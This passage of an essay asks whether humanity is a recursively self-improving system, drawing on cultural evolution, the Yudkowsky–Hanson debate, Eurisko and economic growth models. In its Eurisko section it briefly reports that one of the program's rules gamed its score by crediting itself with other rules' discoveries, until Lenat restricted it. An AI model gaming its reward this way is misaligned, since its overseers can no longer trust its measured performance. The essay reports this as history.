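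Learning from more people doesn't always lead to better designs. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four others. Flight distance improved over successive generations of participants only when each person saw one other person's planes. The researchers suspect that people who saw more had too many designs to keep in mind. The experiment left out cues such as prestige, which might have helped people choose whom to copy. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues accept that such cues could have changed the result.

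So population size probably matters for some skills in some conditions, but it is a poor general explanation of who had which tools. The unit condition requires only that what people can do depends on whom they are connected to, which the critics don't deny. Task specialization, one of their alternative explanations, also depends on people living in a connected society. Tonga provides better evidence of a lost skill than Tasmania does. Weavers there lost a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition, and their successors began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

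Henrich's idea of a population that shares information also suggests where to draw the system's boundary. People belong to the same system if an improvement by one can reach the others. By this measure, Tasmania and mainland Australia were separate systems for about ten thousand years. The bow spread over much of the world but never became part of Aboriginal Australian technology. The Americas and Eurasia were almost entirely separate until 1492. Humanity has therefore been one system for only a few centuries, and anyone who describes it as improving itself since the Stone Age is describing several systems that later merged.

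Merged groups can sustain more tools than they had in total when separate. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* describes a model in which groups that meet can combine their inventions, and small changes in population have disproportionate effects on the number of tools. As an illustration, if that number grew with the square of the population, two separate groups with the same 100 tools could sustain 400 after joining. One would expect some effect of this kind if the connected population, rather than the individual, is what improves.

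### A brain made of people

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) go further in *Innovation in the collective brain* and describe the connected population as a kind of brain. They argue that an invention doesn't require a particular genius, just as a thought doesn't require a particular neuron. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Malthus and travelling among islands. In such cases, the ideas were already spreading and somebody was likely to combine them. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely on examples because nobody has checked a random sample of inventions.

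Yudkowsky's constant-brain argument assumes that the thinking mechanism is the individual brain. If humanity is a collective brain, the mechanism would also include the connections between people, such as languages, schools, printing presses and scientific journals. People have repeatedly changed these connections, and some changes have made further changes easier. Humanity might therefore meet the depth condition as a network, even though it fails as a set of individual brains.

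Muthukrishna and Henrich offer preliminary evidence that the network's connections improve with use. In an efficient language, predictable words are short and words that carry more information are longer. Among 11 European languages, those with more speakers came closer to this pattern. The correlation was 0.83, and still 0.77 after they allowed for the languages being related. Eleven languages from one continent can't establish much, and the number of speakers might be a proxy for some other factor. But this is the right kind of evidence to look for, because a better language would help people pass on everything else.

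The comparison with neurons is limited because people, unlike neurons, have their own plans. They keep secrets, compete, and fight wars. Calling the network a brain draws attention to how ideas combine and away from whether anyone is in charge.

### Does a self need a goal?

A program that rewrites itself usually keeps or discards changes according to some goal or score. Humanity has nothing similar. One might conclude that "improvement" makes no sense for humanity, because a change such as a better missile helps the people who launch it at the expense of the people it hits.

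Mesoudi and Thornton run into this problem even with ordinary inventions, because they require an improvement in performance and it isn't always clear how to measure one. A better spear helps feed the hunter's family. A smartphone's benefit is harder to identify, since it probably doesn't help its owner have more surviving children, so they suggest wealth or social status as alternative measures.

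The standard for recursive self-improvement can be narrower, since it only requires a system to get better at making further improvements. People with opposed goals can share that ability. Two countries at war both benefit from knowing more metallurgy, so humanity doesn't need an agreed purpose to become better at finding things out. The lack of one still slows improvement, because a program could devote nearly all its resources to improving itself, whereas humanity spends only a few percent of its income on research. But slower improvement doesn't show that humanity isn't a system that can improve.

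Requiring an *intention* to improve is a different matter, and here it helps to compare humanity with other candidates.

| | Shared goal? | Does anyone or anything aim at improvement? | How improvements reach later improvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No | No | Genes |
| A market | No | Firms aim to improve their products, rarely the market | Copying, trade, competitors going bankrupt |
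| A scientific community | Partly | Yes, including improvements to its methods | Publication and training |
| A single program | Usually a goal or score | Only in some designs | Changes to its code, weights or stored notes |
| Humanity | No | Yes, in many separate places | All of the above |

An intention requirement is attractive because it would exclude natural selection. Natural selection has produced better eyes and brains, but few people would call it a self-improving system.

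Requiring an intention to improve would also exclude many programs. Wang's procedure has no desires, and Eurisko modified its own rules without any idea of improving itself. The definitions in the earlier table don't require an intention either. If a program can improve itself without meaning to, a civilization must be able to as well.

People often do intend to improve things. Muthukrishna and Henrich emphasize luck, citing Charles Goodyear, who discovered how to harden rubber when he accidentally brought it into contact with a hot stove. But Goodyear already knew about the rubber industry's problems, so he recognized the answer when he saw it. Much human progress seems to lie somewhere between blind variation and a plan, because individuals try to improve what they are working on but nobody tries to improve humanity's ability to improve.

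Scientists are a partial exception, because they argue about statistics, demand that others repeat experiments, and set up journals partly in a deliberate attempt to improve how science is done. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) write in *What makes us smart* that scientific, legal and political institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". The scientific community is smaller than humanity and has more of a common purpose, so it is closer to what people usually mean by a self. But it depends on farmers, builders and taxpayers, which will matter for closure.

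### One large mind or many small ones

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. He counts firms and academic communities as collective intelligences, and, loosely, humankind as a whole.

Bostrom measures superintelligence against the present, so present-day humanity can't be a collective superintelligence. But he notes that it comes close by the standard of the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. World population alone has grown at least a thousandfold since then. He also treats unity as a matter of degree, so a loosely connected collective could become a single mind if its parts were integrated tightly enough.

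Yudkowsky likewise doesn't require a single mind in principle. When Chollet complained that theorists of the intelligence explosion think only about individual agents, Yudkowsky replied that it makes little difference whether one imagines a hundred agents or one, provided that together they behave in a coherent, goal-directed way. He thinks humans mostly fail this test, because speech is slow and many scientists talking to one another, whom he describes as "squishy little brains yelling at each other", are not equivalent to one larger scientist.

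Yudkowsky's evidence is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that a thousand brains working in parallel can lose to one slightly better brain.

An individual can beat a collective, as Kasparov did against the World team, but one chess game doesn't show much about science. The World team chose its moves by voting, which is a poor way to combine chess players' abilities. It also had to solve one problem at a time and couldn't build on its work for generations. Kasparov had grown up studying other people's games, so his play also drew on collective knowledge.

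Yudkowsky's better example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. In three days, without studying any human games, it surpassed everything people had worked out about Go over many centuries. So a single program did outdo the accumulated culture, at least on a problem with fixed rules and an unambiguous winner. This refutes the claim that only a society can accumulate knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether a single program could do the same in scientific research, which is what the two sides disagree about.

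Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, come close to claiming that humanity is one self-improving system. They argue that every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new way of thinking together, not from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence increased with the size of social groups. Language then let knowledge build up without each person having to rediscover it, and writing, law and bureaucracy created institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and they write that the accounting system "was functionally more intelligent than he was".

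They see the same pattern inside AI. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, often produce something like an argument between several points of view, although nobody trained them to. When Evans's team strengthened these exchanges, the models solved more hard problems. If a single program reasons well this way, one mind differs less from a group of people talking than Yudkowsky suggests.

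This supports the idea that a group can do intellectual work that none of its members understands, and so that a group can be the thing that improves. It gives much less support to the forecast by Evans and colleagues. They call the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself "almost certainly wrong", but their argument depends on AI following the path of earlier transitions. Those transitions all involved brains that nobody could copy or enlarge, so people mostly had to improve the connections between them. A company that can copy and enlarge a program has other options. Evans and colleagues also don't think humanity is turning into one mind. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city", which suggests a system with many centres and no self in the everyday sense.

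Whether humanity meets the unit condition therefore depends on what "one system" means. If it means that improvements made anywhere can reach the people who make the next ones, humanity now qualifies, though some improvements don't get through. If it means pursuing a goal coherently, humanity doesn't qualify, though a good firm might.

### What comes from outside

The chip maker Intel looks like a firm that improves itself. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who describes how Intel's engineers use computers containing its faster chips to design still faster ones. Naam calls such companies self-improving superintelligences and notes that they tend to grow more slowly as they get larger. Vinding adds that each is a tiny part of the world economy and depends on it entirely.

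Hanson likewise argues that innovation in any one place relies on advances made nearly everywhere else. Intel can't make a better chip without better lenses, purer chemicals and new mathematics, most of which come from others. Engelbart's laboratory also depended on outside advances, and Hanson expects the same of a single AI project.

Humanity comes closer to closure than any of its parts. It must have developed its science itself, because there was nobody else to learn it from. Yudkowsky accepts this when he writes that civilization taught itself by a sort of self-play and "didn't learn from aliens". AlphaGo Zero also taught itself, but people built its computers, wrote its learning procedure and invented the game it played.

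Two things did come to humanity from outside. One is raw material such as sunlight, ores and oil, but these are inputs, like an AI's electricity. The other is the human brain, which natural selection produced. Even the brain may not have come entirely from outside. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that brains grew partly because there was more and more useful knowledge for them to hold, and that cooking and better hunting supplied the energy for the extra tissue. Even if selection counts as an outside designer, a seed AI would have had one too, in its programmers, and Yudkowsky doesn't disqualify it for that. A self-improving system only has to do without outside help once it has started.

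A sceptic can reply that humanity trivially lacks an outside improver, because the word "humanity" already includes everyone who could be one. Any system is closed if we draw its boundary widely enough. The whole universe gets no outside help, but nobody thinks this makes it a self-improving system.

Having no outside proves nothing by itself, as the objection says. But the closure condition also requires a system to supply what its own improvement needs. An isolated system can fail to do this and stagnate, as humanity could have but did not. If Henrich is right, this happened in Tasmania, which was closed for ten thousand years and gradually lost skills. Even if he is wrong about Tasmania, his equation describes how such a loss could happen, and the small groups in Derex's experiment did lose the fishing net with nobody outside to remind them of it.

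People in the Americas developed farming, cities and writing with practically no contact with Eurasia, so closure doesn't depend on including everybody. A large enough fraction of humanity, cut off from the rest, could keep improving for thousands of years, at least at the level of technology they had then. It is much less clear that any one continent could keep improving computer chips today, because the work draws on specialists and suppliers in so many countries.

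A sceptic can fairly demand that the system's boundary be the same when we ask whether humanity acts as a unit and when we ask whether it supplies its own needs. A research laboratory acts as a unit because it has a common purpose, but it imports almost everything it uses. The world economy, which imports nothing, has no such purpose. Anyone who wants a single system to meet both conditions has to accept a loose one, held together by the exchange of knowledge and goods.

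The same rule applies to AI. A model that designs its successor looks self-sufficient if the system's boundary includes the data centre, the chip factories and the power stations, but then most of the system is people and their machines. Anthropic's definition avoids this problem by treating computing power as an outside input, like sunlight. That is reasonable for a company that wants to know when it no longer needs its researchers, but it means an AI could meet the definition while relying on the rest of the world for computing power, which humanity has to make for itself.

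## How strong the feedback loop has to be

A system can improve itself without outside help and still fail the strength condition if its gains soon run out. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) gives the fullest account of this condition. He wrote it when he and Hanson were stuck on what "recursion" meant. It begins with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it.

### One bond is not enough

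A friend urges the man to discover compound interest, and he makes a series of offers:

1. He buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. He points out that he has used his earnings to raise his earnings. But his total earnings after *t* years have only gone from 100,000*t* to 100,500*t*, which is still a straight line.
2. He offers to buy a $100 bond every year. Yudkowsky tests this by imagining that $10,000 falls out of the sky. Someone who buys $100 of bonds whatever happens will spend the windfall, and his later earnings will be the same as without it.
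3. He offers to invest 0.1 percent of everything he earns, including the interest. A windfall would now raise his later earnings, so there is a lasting loop. But at 5 percent interest, his income would take about 14,000 years to double.
4. He starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest. His holdings grow by 0.8 × 5 = 4 percent a year, double about every eighteen years, and reach about $711,000 after fifty.

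The third case matters most for the question about humanity. Yudkowsky accepts that it is "genuinely" recursive but extremely weak, so a process can meet the loop condition without meeting the strength condition. Showing that some inventions help people make others establishes only the loop condition.

### What the loop does to growth

The general method starts with a process whose total so far, *y*, depends only on how much time has passed: *y* = *F*(*t*). Adding recursion makes the speed of growth, *dy*/*dt*, depend on the total instead: *dy*/*dt* = *F*(*y*). The shape of the growth then depends on *F*. The table leaves out constants that don't affect this shape.

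| Type of *F* | Without the loop | With the loop | Growth with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | *y* = *c* | *y* = *ct* | A straight line |
| Proportional | *y* = *At* | *y* = *e*<sup>*At*</sup> | Exponential, like compound interest |
| Exponential | *y* = *e*<sup>*t*</sup> | *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*) | Infinite at time *C* |
| Logarithmic | *y* = ln *t* | roughly *t* ln *t* | Faster and faster, but by a shrinking percentage |

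If *F* is constant, a larger total doesn't make growth faster, just as a fixed salary doesn't rise when the earner has more in the bank.

Yudkowsky illustrates the exponential case with Intel's engineers. Under Moore's law, in the loose sense he uses, computers double in speed every eighteen months. He imagines that the engineers, and everyone else in the economy, are themselves software running on the chips they make. The first doubling takes eighteen months, but the engineers now think twice as fast, so the next takes nine, then four and a half, and so on. The times add up to 36 months, by which point the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky doesn't think this could happen, since physics limits computation, and he calls the scenario unrealistic anyway. The same equation also allows for long delays. If the next advance needs ten years of thought, the engineers have to do ten years' worth of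 thinking at whatever speed they have reached.

Yudkowsky mentioned the logarithmic case in a comment and said that with "sublinear returns" the version with the loop would be slower than the original. This is wrong for his own example. After 100 units of time, the original reaches ln 100, or about 4.6. With the loop and a starting value of 2, *y* reaches about 495. A process like this keeps growing forever without exploding, and over those 100 units its growth rate falls from about 35 percent per unit of time to just over 1 percent.

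That possibility weakens an argument Yudkowsky had made four days earlier. In the debate volume, he says that a process that feeds back into itself "should either flatline or blow up", because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. The philosopher Toby Ord describes a standard family of equations in which a quantity *y* grows at a speed equal to *y* raised to some power. At a power of 0, growth is linear. Between 0 and 1 it is faster than linear but slower than exponential, at 1 it is exponential, and above 1 *y* becomes infinite in a finite time. Steady exponential growth needs a power of exactly 1, but any power between 0 and 1 gives a loop that keeps going without blowing up.

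Yudkowsky argues from history that, since people with constant brains have already produced roughly exponential progress, letting that progress improve the brains should give the exponential row of the table. This assumes improving minds yields about as much as improving technology has. Yudkowsky admits that it might not, and calls this a small loophole. It seems larger to anyone who, like Hanson, thinks minds improve through thousands of separate details.

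Ord adds that the time for each trip around the loop must shrink towards zero, a requirement the continuous equations don't show. If every trip takes at least a fixed amount of time, growth can't become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is. This limit would apply to any human loop that has to wait for children to grow up and learn a profession, although loops that run through tools can be much quicker.

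### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky also measures strength with the multiplication factor, *k*, which he takes from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to split another atom.

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team tested a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago, pulling out its last control rod in stages. After each earlier stage, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the final stage, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes. *k* was then 1.0006, and at 0.9994 the reaction would have died out.

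Yudkowsky's simplest example from computing is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster without changing what they do. Running it on its own code usually speeds it up only once, because the faster compiler produces the same output as the slow one, just sooner. But a compiler that normally runs out of time while looking for improvements could find more of them once it was faster. If the first pass makes it 20 percent faster and each later gain is a fifth of the one before (*k* = 0.2), the total speedup goes from 20 percent to 24, then 24.8, and never passes 25.

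The next table starts with one unit of improvement and counts it as the first round. With *k* below 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − *k*).

| *k* | Gain in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0000005 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.4 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

The first few rounds look much alike whether *k* is 0.9 or 1.1. After three rounds, the totals are 2.7 and 3.3. A process with *k* below 1 can also produce a great deal before it stops. At Fermi's 0.9994, one neutron would lead to a total of about 1,667 before the chain ran out. A long list of human inventions that led to other inventions is therefore compatible with a *k* below 1.

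Yudkowsky acknowledges a serious weakness in the analogy. Discoveries differ from one another in a way that neutrons don't, and nobody has a common unit for counting how many new ones each discovery produces. He suggests that if improvements trigger others regularly enough, one can set aside the individual cases and consider the average. His claim that human knowledge has a *k* above 1 is a judgement about that average, made without measurement.

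### Eurisko

In real programs, *k* can fall as the easy improvements run out. Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976, after his earlier program, AM, had stopped making progress in mathematics. AM used rules of thumb to find interesting ideas but couldn't discover good new rules. As Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), the new program stored its rules in the same format as the ideas they worked on, so the rules could change one another.

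Eurisko did get slightly better at improving itself. In one case it loosened a rule that required a situation to pass several tests, so that passing any one of them was enough. The new rule applied more often but was no more useful. Eurisko deleted it, wrote some rules that would have prevented the mistake, and kept one of them along with a variant of another.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits designing a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had played it. Most players entered the 1981 national tournament with about 20 large ships, each carrying a huge gun. Eurisko, which had spent many hours simulating battles, won with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with lots of small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, its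 fleet lost about 15 ships and sank only 5, but by the fifth exchange the enemy had none left.

The organizers then changed the rules, which made much of the fleet's design useless. But Eurisko had also learned general lessons, such as that the best design is usually near an extreme but not at it. It used these to design a very different fleet, with fast ships and no armour, and won again in 1982. The lessons from one year made the next year's designs easier to find, as the loop condition requires.

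But Eurisko had Lenat's help. Every morning he went through the night's results, removed bad rules and rewarded good ones. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and the program 40. Eurisko's attempts to rewrite its own control code always led to bugs. One of its rules earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of other rules' finds, and Lenat eventually had to stop the program from changing a small part of its code. In mathematics, about 500 hours of work produced eleven valuable new rules, but no powerful ones specific to the branches it was studying.

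There are several explanations for why Eurisko eventually stalled. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown write that discovering new rules turned out to be much harder than anyone had realized, and emphasize the importance of how a program represents its ideas. Lenat's 1983 paper describes this problem in AM. A small change to a two-line definition often produced another useful idea. But AM's successes made further successes harder, because as it built on its discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page, and small changes to those rarely produced anything useful.

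Lenat also came to think that Eurisko lacked general knowledge. According to LessWrong's article on the program, he originally started Cyc, a project to encode such knowledge, for Eurisko's use. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had ignored it. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search, and that typing in facts wouldn't provide it. If Lenat was right, a program that could change its own rules stalled because it lacked general knowledge. That would be a problem for the constant-brain argument, which treats knowledge as the less important level. Outsiders couldn't examine the program for decades because its source code came to light only after Lenat's death in 2023.

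LessWrong nevertheless calls Eurisko one of the first recursively self-improving systems. Ord likewise applies "recursive self-improvement" to cases where "the gains quickly fizzle out", so his definition doesn't require the feedback loop to have any minimum strength. People who use the term this way can't exclude humanity just because its progress might stall.

### Changing the tools and watching the speed

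A growth curve alone can't show that a loop produced it. Yudkowsky points out that the history of computer speeds fits the hypothesis that Moore's law depends on how long researchers have been thinking no better than the hypothesis that it depends on how many times Mars has gone around the Sun. Testing for a strong loop requires changing the total and seeing how its growth rate responds, as in the example of the $10,000 from the sky.

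In 2008, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to Intel's progress if its engineers could use only computers from 1998, or if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they couldn't copy the technology. He guessed that the doubling time for chip speed would change from eighteen months to nineteen with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones, and he invited anyone from Intel to correct him. If the engineers were instead software running on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make progress 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 times as fast.

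In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a former Intel engineer called Jed wrote that more computing power leads to faster progress, and that the relationship is probably close to linear. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and improving that takes physical experiments, many of which wouldn't go any faster. For his estimate, he assumed that better computers wouldn't help improve the process at all.

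Jed's answer suggests that Intel's loop was strong in chip design and perhaps weak in manufacturing. He observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex. Much of the extra computing power had gone into keeping up with the extra difficulty. Progress can depend heavily on a loop without getting faster, so passing the test doesn't show that growth accelerates.

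Tyler, who was also in the thread, argued that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on the company's own productivity, but helped people everywhere make the software, screens and websites that its engineers then used. He called the chips "just one organ" of a self-improving civilization. If he is right, the test has to cover the whole civilization rather than Intel alone.

Nobody can run this test, but we can work out what it would involve. It would take a tool away from a group of people, keep their number and their brains the same, and measure how quickly they make further discoveries rather than how much they already know.

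Without computers, science would slow down but not stop, since physicists and chemists made rapid progress before 1940 with hardly any. Some work that depends on enormous calculations, such as designing modern chips, would become impossible. Without printing as well, someone would have to copy every result by hand, and most researchers would never see most of the others' results. Without writing, people couldn't compare observations made centuries apart or check a long proof. They could still improve crops, boats and pots, and farming began before writing. But it's hard to see how they could develop modern physics, or discover more than a small fraction of what a literate society would in the same time.

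This experiment can mislead in two ways. A society organized around a tool suffers when the tool disappears, even if people could have managed well without ever having it, so the experiment has to allow them time to adapt. Tools can also substitute for one another. Losing printing would have crippled science in 1800 but would matter much less now, because researchers can read on screens. Removing one tool at a time could therefore make each look unimportant, so the experiment should remove all three together.

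Adding tools has a smaller effect than removing them. Scholars in 1300 would have gained something from a printing press, but few people could read, and books also required paper. Researchers today would welcome computers from 2050, but a drug trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years. When progress needs several things at once, losing one can do enormous damage, while getting more of it helps only until something else runs short. Humanity probably depends heavily on its past improvements, but doubling them wouldn't necessarily double the speed of progress.

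Whether writing, printing and computers form a repeating loop is also debatable. They might be three separate improvements made at different times. In the debate volume, Yudkowsky distinguishes *cascades*, in which one thing leads to a different thing, from *cycles*, in which the same step happens again and again. Farming led to trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing, which makes this sequence a cascade. The invention of calculus was not a step in a cycle either, because repeating what Newton did would not produce a calculus twice as powerful.

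But an AI couldn't repeat the same improvement either. As Yudkowsky says, it would have to invent a new one each time, and he is willing to ignore the differences between improvements if one leads regularly enough to the next. The same standard should apply to humanity, so we need to check the historical record to see how regularly human inventions have led to others.

### Recursive compared with what?

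Hanson didn't think any of this had made the term clear. He wrote that "recursive" could mean that growth accelerates, which leaves open whether any particular scenario is recursive, even one where faster researchers work on making themselves faster. Or it could mean a loop of growth factors, each encouraging the next, which leaves open whether growth accelerates, because in some such loops it doesn't. Hanson had assumed that Yudkowsky meant a loop. If Yudkowsky meant that growth accelerates, Hanson thought the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

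Yudkowsky rejected both definitions. He said that adding a recursion means taking a situation that might be described by *y* = *F*(*t*) and describing it by *dy*/*dt* = *F*(*y*) instead. Hanson objected that this is all or nothing, since an equation either has the second form or it doesn't, and asked how Yudkowsky could then say that Engelbart was "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart had lacked a *strong, sustained* recursion. His tools were like bonds that paid too little interest to buy many more.

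Hanson then pointed out that the discussion of Intel contained no differential equations. It was about whether better chips help engineers make better chips, which is the loop definition again. Yudkowsky replied that recursion is a difference between one version of a system and another, not something "true or false of a given system". For Intel, he said, the question is whether different computers would change its progress tremendously or only a little.

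Hanson's last objection was that Yudkowsky hadn't said what distinguishes a "tremendous" influence from a small one. Yudkowsky might be able to define the difference in a very simple model, but Hanson didn't see how to extend that definition to more realistic ones.

Ord's equations show that, in a simple model, the type of growth depends on how much the speed of improvement rises when the total doubles. If the speed also doubles, growth is exponential. If it rises by only 41 percent, the speed varies with the total to the power 0.5, and growth is slower than exponential. If it rises by 183 percent, the power is 1.5, and growth reaches infinity in a finite time. So a large influence could be defined as one that at least doubles the speed when the total doubles.

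The answer depends on the unit. If the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially, growth measured in transistors speeds up as the total rises, which looks like a loop. But the same growth measured in doublings is steady, at one doubling every so many months, whatever the total. Transistors at least have an obvious unit, whereas knowledge and the ability to invent things do not. Hanson's doubt therefore seems justified for humanity, and anyone who claims that humanity's loop is strong has to say what they are measuring.

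Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also focuses on amounts. Its key issue is the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking ability to improve itself. The paper doesn't require deciding separately whether the system is recursive.

If recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, the question "Is humanity a recursively self-improving system?" is incomplete until we say which version we are comparing humanity with. One option, close to what Tyler has in mind, is a version that keeps its knowledge but can never use one discovery to help make another. Compared with that version, actual humanity is recursive, and the thought experiment about writing suggests that the difference is large. Another option is a version whose members can redesign their own brains or run on the chips they make.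 Actual humanity lacks that recursion, and Yudkowsky is right to say that the future may contain a loop that the past did not.

Both comparisons are legitimate, and Tyler and Yudkowsky can each be right about his own. But Yudkowsky breaks his rule when he calls Eurisko more recursive than humans, because that compares different systems and implies that recursion is a property they have in different degrees. The usual definitions also treat recursive self-improvement as a property that a system has or lacks. Anyone who uses them can still ask whether humanity is a recursively self-improving system, but has to specify how strong a feedback loop must be to count.

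## Whether human progress has accelerated as a strong loop predicts

Economists who study growth use a more detailed version of Yudkowsky's *dy*/*dt* = *F*(*y*). It separates the ideas people already have from the number of people looking for new ones:

*dA*/*dt* = *θ* · *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> · *A*<sup>*φ*</sup>

- *A* is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas, and *dA*/*dt* is the speed at which it grows.
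- *L* is the number of people looking for ideas. In early history this means everyone, and in recent decades it means researchers.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra people help. At 1, twice as many people make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- *φ* (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. They make it easier if φ is positive, harder if φ is negative, and make no difference if φ is zero.
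- *θ* (theta) is a constant that covers everything else, such as how well institutions support invention.

If φ is positive, knowledge meets the loop condition even without population growth. The size of φ determines whether it also meets the strength condition. In the table, the number of researchers is constant, and technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 percent a year.

| φ | Technology after 100 years | Annual growth by then |
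|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.2 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 3 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 2% |
| 1.5 | infinite | infinite |

If φ is below 1, technology keeps improving forever, but by a percentage that shrinks towards zero. The economist Charles Jones argued in the 1990s that φ is below 1, because growth in the United States had not sped up even though the number of researchers had risen enormously. Steady exponential growth then requires a steadily growing number of researchers. If their number grows by *n* percent a year, technology eventually grows by *λn*/(1 − *φ*) percent a year. With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, 1 percent more researchers every year gives 2 percent growth.

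### When more technology meant more people

For most of history, technology itself supplied the extra people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, describes a loop with these steps:

1. Better technology, such as farming, lets the same land feed more people.
2. The population grows until the average person is about as poor as before.
3. A larger population contains more people who are clever or lucky enough to invent something. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so everyone benefits.
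4. Technology therefore improves faster, and the population grows faster too.

In the simplest version, φ is 1 and the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. A population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms, so the population would become infinite on a definite date.

This loop can also make up for a φ well below 1. If land accounts for a third of output, as Kremer suggests it might in a poor farming economy, the population that technology can support rises with the cube of *A*. Substituting *A*<sup>3</sup> for *L* (with λ at 1) makes *dA*/*dt* proportional to *A*<sup>3 + *φ*</sup>, so growth accelerates as long as φ is above −2. Progress could speed up even if each discovery made the next one considerably harder, because many more people would be looking for it.

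Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population spanning a million years. The population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent a year from then until AD 1, 0.073 percent until 1600, and about 2 percent in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

A second test compares regions that were cut off from each other around 10,000 BC, when melting ice caps flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. Kremer points out that if size made no difference, the chance of the four falling in this order would be only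 1 in 24.

That isn't much evidence. Four regions are a tiny sample, and larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer also relies on the account of Tasmania's lost skills that Vaesen and colleagues dispute. Population density fits the pattern less well than technology does, since Tasmania may have been more densely populated than mainland Australia.

### One curve or several jumps

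Kremer's model implies a single curve that bends upwards throughout history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead describes the world economy as passing through a few long periods of steady growth, with a much faster rate in each:

| Period | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

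Hanson's model fits the data with an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best single curve of Kremer's simple type. But it has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. The economy had also not yet reached the model's growth rate for industry, which it was supposed to be approaching around 2020. Hanson suggests that new modes might become possible only once the economy is large enough. If the next jump resembled the earlier ones, the economy would double every week or two, or within days in Hanson's later version.

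The difference between the two accounts matters a good deal to whether humanity is a recursively self-improving system. In Kremer's account, improvement continually speeds up further improvement, while in Hanson's, the loop sustains steady growth for thousands of years and very rarely changes pace.

David Roodman tested whether the jumps might be noise around a single curve. In a 2020 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he describes a model in which random events such as plagues affect all later growth. He fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC, when about 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, to 2019. In his best fit, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by a little under half. This effect is weaker than in Kremer's simple model, but it still produces infinite output, most likely around 2047.

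Roodman takes the result to mean that a system which grows faster as it gets larger is unstable, and could collapse as well as explode. He doesn't believe that output will become infinite. His model also fits badly in two periods. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated histories, and growth later in the nineteenth century was also surprisingly fast. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The Industrial Revolution and the recent past therefore both look like real breaks.

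Ben Garfinkel objects that the early figures are too unreliable for us to know whether growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's table puts world population at 170 million in AD 1 and 265 million in 1000, which implies growth of 0.044 percent a year. If the population in AD 1 was actually 255 million, growth over those thousand years was close to zero. Garfinkel would also be surprised if one variable and some noise could describe ten thousand years of very different economies.

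In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics is of doubtful value. But he thought Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, because growth can explode as long as the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, even if not proportionally. Roodman also accepted that growth might have accelerated in separate episodes, and praised Garfinkel's evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

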